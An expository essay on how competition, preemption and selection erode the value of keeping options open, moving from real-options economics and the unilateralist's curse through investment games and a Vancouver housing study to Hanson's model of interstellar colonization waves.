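# How competition and selection erode the preservation of options

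## What does it mean to keep options open, and how can competition interfere?

Option preservation means avoiding steps that nobody can undo, so that later and better-informed choices stay possible. A government preserves options when it postpones felling an old forest, as does a company when it delays building a factory with only one possible use. Economists worked out the theory in the 1970s for a single decision-maker. Philosophers have since applied the idea to far larger choices, such as whether humanity should settle other stars and for what purpose. These larger choices rarely belong to one decision-maker. Several states, firms or individuals may each be able to take the step, and if one of them waits, another can still act.

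### Irreversibility and option value

Every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs in one direction. Sunstein (2008) raised this problem in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, writing about environmental law, which often invokes irreversibility but seldom defines it well. Economists define it more narrowly. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines a decision as irreversible if it commits resources or creates costs that nobody can later recover or reverse. Irreversibility in this sense comes in degrees. For example, a new forest on cleared land may look much like the old one but have a different ecology.

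Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can lower its expected net benefit, and that efficient policy will then usually restrict the project to some extent. The economist Claude Henry published a closely related analysis in the same year. Both works, as Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, summarise them, found that a decision-maker who ignores the prospect of learning more will undervalue preservation and lean too far towards immediate development. The missing amount is the option value: what it is worth to be able to decide later, after learning more, instead of now. (Arrow and Fisher said "quasi-option value", because environmental economists already used the shorter name for something else.)

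A small example shows where the value comes from. Suppose that a project is permanent once begun, and that it will either gain 100 or lose 60, with equal chances. Committing now is worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20,

so an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits favours going ahead. Now suppose that one period of waiting reveals which outcome would follow. The decision-maker goes ahead after good news and drops the project after bad news. With a discount rate of 10%, waiting is worth

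(0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0) ÷ 1.1 ≈ 45.

The option value is the difference, about 25. Waiting avoids a 50% chance of losing 60, which is worth 30, but it also delays a possible gain of 100, which costs about 4.5. In this example, waiting is better unless the chance of success is above roughly 87%.

None of this depends on a dislike of risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. Write *a* and *b* for the uncertain future benefits of two courses of action. Then

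E[max(*a*, *b*)] ≥ max(E[*a*], E[*b*]),

where E stands for the expected value. On the left the decision-maker sees the outcome and then picks the better course. On the right the decision-maker fixes one course in advance. In the example the two sides are 50 and 20 before discounting. The left side is never the smaller, so option value is never negative. Fisher also showed that this environmental concept matches, formally, the value that the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck assign to postponing a business investment.

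The argument for waiting depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a real prospect of learning. If waiting revealed nothing, the project above would be worth 20 one period later, or about 18 today, so delay would lose about 2. The learning must also be able to change the decision. In the OECD's illustration, a forest left standing for now is worth 320 in total if its genetic resources prove valuable and 60 if they do not, while clearing it later yields 140 either way. Waiting is worthwhile because the owner would keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second.

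Inaction can also be the irreversible choice. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of a polluted lake. If a regulator limits discharges and then learns that the lake was in no danger, the factories can start discharging again. If the regulator does nothing and the fish die out, controls imposed later may not bring them back. In such a case, keeping options open requires prompt action. The OECD notes that both action and delay are irreversible in climate policy, because money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and the warming caused by delay can't be reversed.

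The practical importance of option value varies widely. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 analysis of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation, but mattered much less than putting a proper price on the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, the value of waiting a year to learn more came to over 75% of what respondents would pay for the improvement. These estimates for forests and lakes give little guidance on kinds of decisions that nobody has faced before.

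### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have made the most ambitious proposal for waiting. They argue for a "long reflection", a long period in which people work out what is ultimately of value before taking irreversible steps such as spreading to the stars. It would begin once humanity had made itself safe from extinction and comparable disasters. MacAskill bases his case on past moral errors. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, and people today are probably making similarly serious mistakes without noticing.

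Suggested lengths for the long reflection range from centuries to millions of years. In two 2018 interviews reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill spoke once of 10,000 years and once of perhaps a million. *Long reflection*, an EA Forum encyclopedia entry, gives Ord's figure as "centuries (or more)" and attributes "thousands or millions of years" to the writer Wei Dai.

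Such delays would only slightly reduce what humanity could eventually reach. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently out of reach every year, and Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that the relative loss is about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, humanity would lose two millionths of what it could otherwise reach by spending 10,000 years on reflection, and 0.02% by spending a million. For a civilization without rivals, a modest chance of correcting one serious moral mistake would easily justify the loss.

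An option's value depends on who ends up exercising it. Lukas Gloor, in an essay that MichaelA quotes, thinks advocates overrate the argument for this reason. In his view, careful and altruistic people will avoid most bad outcomes anyway if they control the future, and the greater danger lies in futures where they have lost control. The economist Robin Hanson and others object that reaching the required safety would itself take irreversible decisions. MacAskill now treats the idea more loosely. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) presents the long reflection as one possible form of a society on course for a very good future, and includes "preserving optionality" among the conditions that would help such a society steer.

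### Leaving something untouched, and holding it

A walker who finds unripe blackberries beside a public path can leave them for a week, but someone else may pick them first. The unclaimed berries are an open-access resource, meaning something valuable that belongs to whoever takes it first. A gardener with the same bush behind a locked gate can also wait a week and still choose between eating the fruit, making jam or leaving it for the birds. Both people have postponed a decision, but the gardener already holds the resource and has postponed only its use.

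Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, quotes a 1919 report by two United States government biologists on the companies that canned salmon in Alaska. The biologists wrote that a canner's competitors "will thankfully accept and place in cans" any salmon he leaves to spawn. They expected the same canners to cooperate in protecting the stock if they could lease or own fishing rights, because those rights would lose value as the fish declined.

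Economists later made the reasoning exact. Scott Gordon showed in 1954 that boats keep entering an open fishery as long as the average catch is worth more than the cost of landing it. By the time they stop, the surplus that the fishery could have produced is gone. One fisher's restraint cannot prevent this, because that fisher cannot keep others out. Anthony Scott pointed out a year later that a sole owner with the right to exclude others would stop much earlier, when one more unit of effort adds less than it costs. Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the "tragedy of the commons" blamed individual freedom and population growth. Karpoff replies that two fishers are enough to cause the problem, and that its root is the lack of exclusive rights. Karpoff has the better argument here, since Gordon's model produces the waste without population growth. If so, patient users lose to their competitors because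 of the rules for acquiring a resource, and better rules can protect them without making anyone less selfish.

Before anyone can hold something, they have to acquire it, and parties may waste a great deal competing to do so. The holder must then be able to keep others out, by law or by force. But the method extends well beyond land and fish. Forethought gives the example of a teenager who has no idea what to do in life and gets a good education in the meantime. The education would be useful for many goals, and the teenager can choose among them later. A rival who commits to a career at sixteen does not take the education away, and in many contests the education is an advantage.

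### Good arrangements and stable ones

Suppose two canners share a river (the figures are invented). If both leave enough salmon to spawn, each earns 10 a year. If both take all they can, each earns 4. If only one holds back, he earns 2 and his rival earns 14. Both canners prefer mutual restraint to mutual overfishing, but restraint will not last by itself, because either of them could raise his income from 10 to 14 by taking all he can.

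An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In this river, the only equilibrium is for both canners to overfish, because a canner who switched to restraint alone would see his income fall from 4 to 2. Suppose instead that each canner had a separate stream with its own stock, and neither could fish in the other's. Restraint would then earn 10 and overfishing 4, whatever the neighbour did, so restraint would be the equilibrium. The canners' characters and the biology of the fish are the same in both cases. Showing that everyone would be better off if everyone waited is therefore not enough to show that anyone will wait.

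### Three ways to lose options among many actors

*Strategic haste* depends on foresight. The walker on the public path may pick sour blackberries today because she expects someone else to pick them tomorrow. This is preemption, which means acting early only because a rival might otherwise act first. If she were sure that nobody else was coming, she would wait, so believable assurances can remove the motive. The project in the earlier example carries the same risk, because waiting is worth 45 only if the project is still available next period.

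*Selection* works even if nobody looks ahead. Suppose some canners on a coast overfish out of habit and others hold back out of habit. Those who overfish earn more this season and buy more boats, while some of those who hold back go out of business. After a few seasons, people who overfish own most of the boats, although no canner has changed his mind or thought about his rivals. A selection effect is a change in which some behaviours become common because they spread or survive better, whether or not anyone intended it. Assurances do not help here, since fear of rivals did not cause the overfishing. Selection can also favour patience. If each canner owned a stream, those who let their fish spawn would catch more in later years and could buy out the others.

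*Simple numbers* can be enough without any rivalry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of agents who all want only the common good, and any one of whom can take some step on behalf of everyone. Each agent makes an independent estimate of whether the step would do good, and acts if the answer is yes. Suppose that the step is in fact harmful and that each agent has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial. With *N* agents, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

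1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If the true value of the step is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 16%. The probability that at least one agent acts is then about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. In one of the paper's scenarios, twenty nations could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least one would wrongly go ahead is about 97%.

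The authors named this the unilateralist's curse. Their clearest historical case is the wild rabbit in Australia. Many landowners could have introduced it, and in 1859 one of them, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England, expecting them to provide some hunting and do little harm. Irreversibility makes the curse worse, because people who hold back can reconsider every year, but no one can undo a release. The size of the effect depends on the actors' errors being independent. Twenty governments that relied on the same scientific advice and made the same mistakes with it would be hardly more likely to go wrong than one.

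Agents who understand the problem can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before they act alone. In one version of the model, two agents do best if they act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four agents if they act only on an estimate above 1. Agents can also agree to decide together, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 could settle guidelines. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied their peers, which is an objection to such deference. They answer that people may remember successes more easily than failures.

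Exclusive control is another remedy because it reduces the number of parties who can act. The paper tests a deliberately arbitrary version in which only the tallest agent may decide. This removes the group's bias towards action and does almost as well as more elaborate methods, but it doesn't protect against the tallest agent's own bad judgment.

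## Why do rivals commit before waiting has paid off?

The project in the earlier example would either gain 100 or lose 60. It was worth 20 to someone who committed at once and about 45 to someone who waited a period to learn the outcome. Now suppose several firms could take it on. The first to commit gets all of it, and firms that commit in the same period share the gain or loss equally.

If two firms both wait, each can expect 45 ÷ 2 = 22.5. A firm that commits now while the other waits gets the whole project, but it can expect only 20 because it lacks the information that waiting would provide. Neither firm gains by committing first, so it is an equilibrium for both to wait. It is also an equilibrium for both to commit now, because a firm that expects its rival to commit would get nothing by waiting and can expect 20 ÷ 2 = 10 by committing too.

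| Value to a firm | if its rival waits | if its rival commits now |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 22.5 | 0 |
| Committing now | 20 | 10 |

Both firms do better if both wait, but each needs to be very confident that the other will. Let *q* be the probability that the rival waits. Waiting is worth 22.5*q*, and committing now is worth 20*q* + 10(1 − *q*). Waiting is worth more only if *q* is above 0.8, so a firm that is 75% sure its rival will wait should still commit.

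With a third firm, waiting is no longer an equilibrium. If all three wait, each can expect 15, but any one of them could get 20 by committing now. Committing is also better if another firm commits, because a firm that waits then gets nothing. All three therefore commit, and each ends up with 20 ÷ 3, or about 6.7. Together they get 20 instead of 45. The missing 25 is the option value, which is lost to all of them because they gave up the chance to drop a bad project.

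In general, *n* firms can all keep waiting only if 1/*n* of the value of waiting is at least the value of committing alone. In this example the limit is two firms, but it rises with the possible loss. If that loss were 90 instead of 60, nine firms could wait, because waiting would still be worth 45 (an informed firm never incurs the loss) while committing now would be worth only 5. If the possible loss were 100, committing now would be worth nothing, and rivalry would give firms no reason to hurry. The projects most exposed to preemption are therefore those that look fairly good on present evidence.

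### Racing for an earlier date

The example has only two dates, and the race can start much earlier if firms can choose among many. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied firms deciding when to adopt an innovation. An early adopter pays more, but it can deter its rival from following soon, because the second adopter faces a competitor and may not recover the cost.

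Suppose that adopting first in year 5 is worth 30 and following later is worth 12. Each firm would rather go first in year 4 than follow, even if the higher cost of adopting earlier reduces the value of going first to 25. The same reasoning applies to year 3 and to each earlier date, until going first is worth only 12. Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalization ("rent" here means profit beyond what is needed to make the investment worthwhile). With two firms, the threat of preemption eliminates the whole advantage of going first. They found that this equality does not hold in general with more than two firms.

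They also found an exception when the gain from preempting is small enough. Both firms can then adopt late and together in equilibrium, which is the best outcome they can reach while acting alike. The two-firm project above meets this condition, since preempting yields 20 and waiting yields 22.5. Steg (2015), in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, also found new equilibria in standard two-firm investment models that improve on those already known. Early investment is therefore sometimes only one of several possible outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information*, firms do not know each other's costs, and the price at which a firm invests can lie anywhere between the break-even level and the level a monopolist would choose, depending on how much the firm fears preemption.

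### More competitors, a smaller premium

Firms can make many investments in stages, as when a manufacturer adds a little capacity this year and a little more in three years. *Option Exercise Games* (Grenadier, 2002) models an industry in which identical firms expand irreversibly while demand changes unpredictably. The premium is the amount by which a new unit's expected value must exceed its cost before a firm builds it. A firm with a premium of zero builds as soon as it expects to break even.

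Steg (2009), in *Irreversible Investment in Oligopoly*, solved a slightly more general version explicitly. Let *n* be the number of firms and *α* the elasticity of demand, meaning the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Let *p*\* be the price at which a new unit just breaks even, allowing for the effect of everyone's later expansion. Firms then invest when the price reaches

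*p*\* × *αn* ÷ (*αn* − 1),

which corresponds to a premium of 1 ÷ (*αn* − 1). With an elasticity of 2, a single firm waits for a premium of 1 ÷ 1, or 100%. Two firms wait for 1 ÷ 3, or 33%, and ten firms for 1 ÷ 19, or about 5%.

A firm that expands lowers the price of everything it already sells. A monopolist bears all of the lost revenue, so it holds back, while one of ten equal firms bears only a tenth and its competitors bear the rest. The premium would shrink in this way even if no firm feared its rivals and each knew exactly what the others were going to do.

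Firms can also delay building considerably when the premium is zero and competition has wiped out the profit from waiting. New capacity limits how far the price can rise in good times, but nobody can remove capacity in bad times, so even the most competitive firm needs a high price before it expects to break even. With an interest rate of 5%, demand with no trend, and volatility of 20% a year, the formula in Steg (2024), *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, gives a *p*\* of about 1.86 times the price that would cover the cost if nobody ever built again.

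Grenadier's result assumes that firms choose complete investment plans at the start and never react to each other. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, pointed out that a firm free to react would not stick to such a plan, because it could invest slightly sooner and take over the expansion its rivals had intended. They described an equilibrium in which firms do react, every firm invests at the break-even point, and the option to delay is worth nothing. In Steg's later model, two firms are enough to produce this outcome, whereas Grenadier's formula would leave them a premium of 33%.

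Reactions can also protect patience. Steg showed that two firms fall into what he calls a "preemption trap" if both invest whenever the price passes a fixed level. They can avoid it if both instead invest when the price reaches

*p*\* + *c* ÷ (capital of the larger firm),

where *c* is a positive constant. If one firm now tries to get ahead, its own growth lowers the price at which both will invest from then on. It gains some sales today and loses margin on everything it sells later. The threat is credible because investing at the lower price really is each firm's best response by that stage. The firms need no agreement and no special punishment. Larger values of *c* preserve more of the value of waiting, but only up to a limit. With an elasticity of 2, the limit works out at a starting premium of 33%, the same as Grenadier's for two firms, and the premium falls as the firms grow.

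Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Older models, in which a leader captures the market by building early, assume that demand never grows and equipment never wears out. In a market that keeps changing, the smaller firm can invest just enough to make the leader's head start unprofitable. The equilibrium of this type that is best for the firms reproduces Grenadier's outcome. Novy-Marx also describes an equilibrium in which the firms share a monopolist's profits, but it requires each firm to detect and respond to any deviation instantly.

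Both solutions work only if firms will have more to compete for later. A firm that overbuilds this year can suffer for it next year, but the example at the start of this section has only one project. Once a firm takes it, that firm has nothing more to lose and its rivals have nothing left to withhold from it.

### Rivals who differ

City centres contain empty lots that someone could profitably build on today. Property development is highly competitive, so Grenadier's formula suggests such lots should be rare. In a draft of *An Equilibrium Model of Investment Under Uncertainty*, Novy-Marx (2003) used these lots to argue that the formula applies to a special kind of industry, where any firm can add a small unit of capacity at the same cost as any other.

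Real firms often have something to lose by expanding. The owner of an empty lot may be considering a thirty-storey office tower. The owner of the fifteen-storey apartment block next door would have to demolish it and give up the rents before she could build a tower of her own, so she is not yet a serious competitor. She may become one if the city grows enough to justify sixty storeys and the empty lots have run out. Aircraft makers were in a similar position in the early 2000s. A new jumbo jet would damage Boeing's large business selling 747s, but Airbus had no jumbo to protect, so Airbus could expect to move first.

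Such differences mean that firms invest in a rough order, and a firm whose turn has come can take its time. In the model, firms of different sizes pay both to build and to abandon what they already have. Even when there are infinitely many firms, they wait for a significant premium and pass up some projects that would make money. The 2007 version of the paper, Novy-Marx (2007), makes the stronger claim that, once the model is fitted to observable data, competition leaves the premium as large as in the standard theory of a firm acting alone.

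Competition even gives investors a reason to delay, because it limits their gains but not their losses. When demand rises, firms build, and the new supply holds the price down. When demand falls, the buildings remain, so supply doesn't shrink to soften the drop in price.

Grenadier and Novy-Marx therefore disagree mostly about which industries resemble which model, and each can be right about the industries that fit his own. Ownership of the empty lot is important for preserving the option to build on it, because rivals, however many there are, can take some of the tenants but can't build there.

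### Waiting for someone else to go first

So far the information has arrived by itself after one period, but often it arrives only because someone invests. Suppose two firms each own a copy of the project, both copies will turn out the same way, and the firms can learn the result only if one of them goes ahead. The first firm's project is worth 20. The second firm waits and invests only if the first succeeds, which makes its position worth about 45. Together the two are worth about 65 if one leads and the other follows, compared with 40 if both commit at once.

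Each firm would rather be the follower, so both may hold back. If neither can persuade the other to lead, there is an equilibrium in which each commits with the same small probability *q* in every period. A firm will leave the matter to chance only if leading and waiting are worth the same to it:

20 = 45.5*q* + 18.2(1 − *q*).

The 18.2 is the value of facing the same choice one period later, discounted at 10%. In the solution, each firm has about a one in fifteen chance of moving in any period. On average, nearly seven periods pass before anyone moves, and each firm's expected payoff is just 20. The pair again loses about 25 compared with the best arrangement, so rivalry can waste the value of information through too much delay as well as too little.

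A pioneer may gain a head start and also teach its rivals something. Dahl and Stokkereit (2019) model both effects in *A duopoly preemption game with two alternative stochastic investment choices*. The first of two firms to invest enjoys a monopoly for a fixed time, while the second sees how the first has fared and pays less to enter. In the paper's numerical examples, the firms rush to be first within two separate ranges of market demand and are more reluctant to lead outside them, even though their costs and the rules of competition stay the same.

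### Condominiums in Vancouver

Condominium developers face roughly the decision in these models. They can delay building, they do not know future prices, and they can hardly convert a finished block to another use. Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2009), in *Irreversible investment, real options, and competition*, studied 1,214 projects of at least four units built in the city of Vancouver between 1979 and early 1998. They left out another 83 in neighbourhoods that they could not group into reasonably uniform markets.

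For each month, they estimated the chance that construction would start on a site where it had not yet started. They assumed that construction started a year before the developer received legal title to the separate units, which happens near completion. They measured uncertainty by building a price index for each of seven parts of the city from repeated sales of the same units, then estimating how much the next month's price change might differ from its forecast. They also allowed for price levels, interest rates, building type and project size.

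Uncertainty delayed building. When volatility rose by one standard deviation (a typical-sized fluctuation), the monthly chance of starting fell by 13%, about as much as it would after a 9% fall in prices. This is consistent with the theory of option value, but a simpler explanation is that the developers, many of which were small local firms, may just have disliked risk.

Competition helps separate the two explanations, since a developer's dislike of risk should not depend on how many others plan to build nearby. A site's competitors were the projects within one or two kilometres that were still unbuilt at the time but would later go up. In one version, which counted projects within a kilometre over the following four years, the average site had 23 competitors. A standard rise in volatility reduced the chance of starting by 13% at an average site, but by only 9% at a site with 50% more competitors.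 For the 5% of projects facing the most competitors, uncertainty had almost no effect on timing.

The number of competitors had no detectable effect of its own, which makes it less likely that neighbourhoods with many competitors were just booming, with everybody building quickly. Developers with many rivals had stopped responding to uncertainty, as the theory predicts for firms whose option to wait is no longer worth much.

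Bulan and colleagues also found signs of a more direct kind of preemption. Grenadier had earlier modelled how two owners of neighbouring sites might both rush to build when prices start to fall, each hoping to sell before the other. In Vancouver, at any given level of prices, developers were more likely to build when they could expect prices to fall faster. Each extra percentage point of expected monthly decline was associated with a rise of about 6% to 7% in the chance that they would start building. However, a fast expected rise had a similar effect, so a rush to sell before prices fall cannot be the whole explanation.

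The evidence has weaknesses. The link between competition and uncertainty was statistically clear in some versions of the analysis but only marginal in the version with 23 competitors. The count of competitors includes projects that developers at the time could only guess at. The data exclude land that was still empty in 1998, and so miss the most patient owners. Even so, the study supports the claim that competition erodes the value of waiting, and gives some support to Novy-Marx. With 24 identical firms and an elasticity of 2, Grenadier's formula leaves a premium of about 2%, but developers with an average number of competitors still slowed down noticeably when prices became uncertain. Differences between their sites probably preserved part of the option's value.

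### The conditions for haste

Rivals are most likely to commit early when the first to move takes the prize. If the three firms at the start of this section each owned a secure third of the project, waiting would still be worth 15 to each, but committing early would bring only 6.7, because no firm could take the other two shares. All three would wait. Ownership fully preserves an option, however, only if it covers whatever makes the option valuable. Developers in Vancouver owned their sites but not the future buyers, and those with enough rivals nearby behaved as though waiting had little value.

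Rivals are also more likely to commit early when there are many of them and they are similar. With many rivals, each can expect only a small share of the reward for waiting, but the first to move still gets the full reward for moving first. If the rivals differ, though, most may not be ready to move yet, and the few that are can wait with less risk. Ten firms with the same costs and the same opportunity therefore erode the value of waiting much more than ten firms of which only one is ready.

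The last condition is that nobody can learn about the danger by watching others. A pioneer whose failure ruins only itself provides a useful warning, and its rivals have a reason to let it go ahead. If the failure would harm everyone, watching from a distance protects no one. Return to the two firms competing for a single project, and suppose that the winner keeps the gain but that both firms bear half of any loss, whoever caused it. A firm that commits alone can now expect

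0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 30 = 35,

which is well above the 22.5 from mutual waiting. If its rival commits first, a firm that held back can expect to lose 15, while joining in would bring 10. Two firms are now enough to make haste the only equilibrium. Greater danger does not restore patience as easily as it did before, either. With a possible loss of 100, the project as a whole is worth nothing on present evidence, but a firm that commits alone still expects to gain 25.

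## What does Hanson's model of interstellar colonization predict?

The firms in the previous examples hurry because they expect their rivals to hurry. Robin Hanson's model of interstellar colonization shows how a population can end up racing even if few of its founders cared about speed. Hanson wrote *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) to improve the search for extraterrestrial life. Astronomers had worked out what advanced civilizations could build, but had relied on intuition about what they would choose to do. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for example, reasoned that aggressive societies would destroy themselves before they could spread, so any society old enough to settle the galaxy would be peaceful and slow to expand. Hanson replaced such intuitions with an economic model of many independent colonists, in which the founders' values eventually stop mattering at the frontier.

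### Seeds and oases

Hanson pictures space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars, that hold usable matter and energy. Colonists cross the desert by sending seeds, craft that carry whatever they need to start a new colony. A seed that lands at an empty oasis grows into a colony, which later launches its own seeds towards oases further out.

In Hanson's model, an empty star system (an "oasis") belongs to no one until the first colonizing craft (a "seed") lands there and takes it. Unclaimed oases are therefore an open-access resource. Hanson did not see how anyone could enforce a claim to an empty oasis against craft that travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

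He also assumes that colonists differ in what they value, or come to differ over time, and that each colony is free to act on its own values. In the model, all colonies use the same technology, which no longer improves. He thinks this is plausible once physicists know the laws of nature well and engineers have explored most possible designs. Finally, he assumes that the expansion has gone on for a very long time without meeting colonists from elsewhere.

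### Why only the fastest stay at the frontier

Suppose two lineages leave the same star together. One advances at an average of 0.100c, or 10% of the speed of light, and the other at 0.101c. These averages include the time each generation spends growing at an oasis. After 100,000 years the slower lineage has covered 10,000 light-years and the faster one 10,100, so the faster lineage has had first choice of every oasis in the 100 light-years between them.

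The slower lineage now has no members at the frontier, though nobody has attacked it and it may still be numerous, rich and content further back. If a third lineage manages 0.102c, the current leader will also disappear from the frontier. In the end, the frontier contains only colonists who travel at the highest average speed that a lineage can sustain.

The process resembles the one on the coast where habitual overfishers came to own most of the boats. It doesn't matter whether a lineage is fast because it loves exploring, wants to spread a religion or dislikes its neighbours. Hanson and three co-authors repeated the point in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), calling individual motives "mostly irrelevant" to such selection effects.

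*Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable* (Ochocki and Miller, 2017) describes a similar process in laboratory populations of bean beetles, which spread along rows of dishes connected by short tubes. In nine populations, the beetles bred wherever they had arrived. In nine others, the researchers shuffled the beetles among the dishes every generation, keeping the number in each dish the same, so that the offspring of fast beetles were no more likely than others to start at the front. After ten generations, the unshuffled populations had spread 8.9% farther on average. Their descendants also dispersed farther than those of the shuffled populations when the researchers reared both groups under the same conditions, so the difference was hereditary.

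Chance also had a large effect. The variance in speed was about 41 times as high among the unshuffled populations as among the shuffled ones, and the two slowest populations were unshuffled. One or two beetles often founded the leading dish, and their genes could spread forward even if those beetles were slow. The experiment supports the mechanism Hanson relies on, but it suggests that a lineage can stay at the front of a narrow frontier for a while through luck. His argument is more reliable for a wide frontier over hundreds of generations.

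### Growth at the oases and death between them

The highest sustainable speed depends on how quickly colonies grow and how many seeds die on the way. Hanson combines the two in one expression:

G = R(T − *x*/*v*) ÷ (C × A).

G is the number of surviving seeds that one colony can expect to deliver to the next stop. The other symbols have the following meanings:

- *x* is the distance that a seed flies and *v* is its speed, so *x*/*v* is the time in flight.
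- T is the time from one generation's landing to the next generation's landing. T − *x*/*v* is therefore the time that a colony spends at its oasis, including any delay in stopping there.
- R is the stock of resources that the colony has built up in that time, after paying for its launching equipment.
- C is the cost of one more seed, so R ÷ C is the number of seeds launched, which Hanson calls N.
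- A is the number of seeds that a colony must launch for one to survive the flight, on average.

A lineage advances at an average speed of *x* ÷ T. If G is 2 at the frontier, each colony founds two more, so colonies could launch a little earlier with fewer seeds, or aim a little further and lose more of them, without the lineage dying out. Either change makes the lineage faster, so colonists who make it pull ahead and, after enough generations, become the frontier. A lineage with G below 1 shrinks in every generation and disappears. The frontier can therefore be stable only at the highest value of *x* ÷ T that keeps G at 1 or above, which normally means that G is exactly 1.

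If G is 1, then N equals A, and on average only one of the seeds an oasis launches survives to found a colony, however many it launches.

This has a striking consequence for the length of flights. Suppose that mortality is constant, meaning that a seed runs the same risk of destruction in every light-year. If *λ* is the average distance that a seed would travel before something destroyed it, then A = e^(*x*/*λ*). A colony that launches a million seeds will send them a distance of

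*x* = *λ* × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8*λ*.

In Hanson's model, the seeds fly 13.8 times as far as a typical seed can survive, and 999,999 out of a million are lost. Shorter flights would save most of the seeds, but the lineage would have to stop and rebuild more often, and it would fall behind lineages that made the longer flights.

The same arithmetic makes hardness, Hanson's term for a seed's ability to survive dust grains and cosmic rays, extremely valuable. Suppose a flight is so long that only one plain seed in a trillion completes it. If a better design halves the risk in each light-year, the chance of surviving the whole flight rises to the square root of the old one, or one in a million. Halving the risk again raises the chance to one in a thousand. A trillion plain seeds therefore yield the same expected number of arrivals as a million seeds with half the risk, or a thousand with a quarter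 of it. On this flight, a colony would spend up to a million times as many resources on a seed with half the risk as on a plain one.

### Why the fastest lineages wait

It is tempting to sum up the model as "first and fastest wins", but the lineage that launches first usually isn't the fastest. Suppose that seeds fly at half the speed of light and survive for one light-year on average. A new colony needs time to build its industry, then grows very quickly, and slows down as the best resources run out. With invented figures for that growth, the choice of launch date looks like this:

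| Years at the oasis before launch | Seeds launched | Length of flight (light-years) | Years from landing to landing | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 114 | 0.061c |
| 150 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 178 | 0.078c |
| 300 | 1,000,000,000 | 20.7 | 341 | 0.061c |

The best time for a colony to launch is when its current growth rate has fallen to its average over the whole stay. If it launches after 100 years, it misses a thousandfold increase that would have taken only another 50 years. Waiting until year 300 brings a further thousandfold increase, but this one takes 150 years.

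Hanson proved more generally that, with constant mortality, colonists at the frontier launch only after local growth has begun to slow. He obtained the same result, under slightly different conditions, for colonists throughout a wave that moves outward at a steady speed. Growth on Earth has tended to accelerate. The economy doubled about every thousand years after farming began, and has doubled about every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson concluded that if people alive at the start of interstellar travel wanted their descendants to lead the race, they should not leave the solar system in earnest until that trend had reversed.

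Hanson also found that colonists in a steady wave have infinite patience for investments whose returns keep up with the wave, because the value of landing a seed depends only on its distance from the frontier. In the example, the frontier advances 78 light-years every thousand years, so a colony would give up 100 landings now for 101 landings a thousand years later, as long as the later ones were 78 light-years further out. An investor with an ordinary discount rate would refuse that trade.

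This patience would not help anyone who wanted to stop and think about what the resources are for. A later return at the same place is worth less because the frontier has moved on. A civilization without rivals would lose almost nothing by taking 10,000 years for a long reflection, but in the example, a frontier lineage that paused for that long would end up about 780 light-years behind, and with fixed technology it would have no faster strategy for catching up.

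### What the wave burns and what it leaves

Colonists who are racing pass over resources that yield slow returns. In the example, they leave an oasis once growth there falls below about 9% a year, so material that supports only 3% growth a year remains untouched, however much of it there is. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks standing. Some good oases also go unused, because seeds cannot always detect which ones are still free, and searching for the last few is not worth the effort.

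In *Burning Cosmic Commons*, a message to an online mailing list, Hanson (1999) explained "burning" with an example. If seeds could grow faster in comets than in asteroids, a passing wave of colonization might leave systems with many asteroids and few comets. How large a share of all resources a race would consume is a separate question that depends heavily on the physics of travel.

Hanson thought perhaps the most puzzling astronomical observation was that so much matter and energy in space appears unused. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light, which seemed to rule out large-scale engineering there. Hanson pointed out that a wave of colonization could have passed through long ago without building anything that takes so long to return the resources put into it. Such a wave should have left traces, including used-up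 oases, crashed seeds, a shortage of materials that support rapid growth, and a distant wall of activity at the current frontier.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) acknowledges that if civilizations able to colonize space are extremely rare, their rarity could explain why we see no sign of them, without any colonization wave. Two months later, *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) used the same silence as strong evidence that no civilization within view had ever begun a lasting expansion. That argument assumes that colonists would fill almost every available niche and visibly change the places they settled. The two papers are consistent only if the waste that a first wave leaves behind is temporary.

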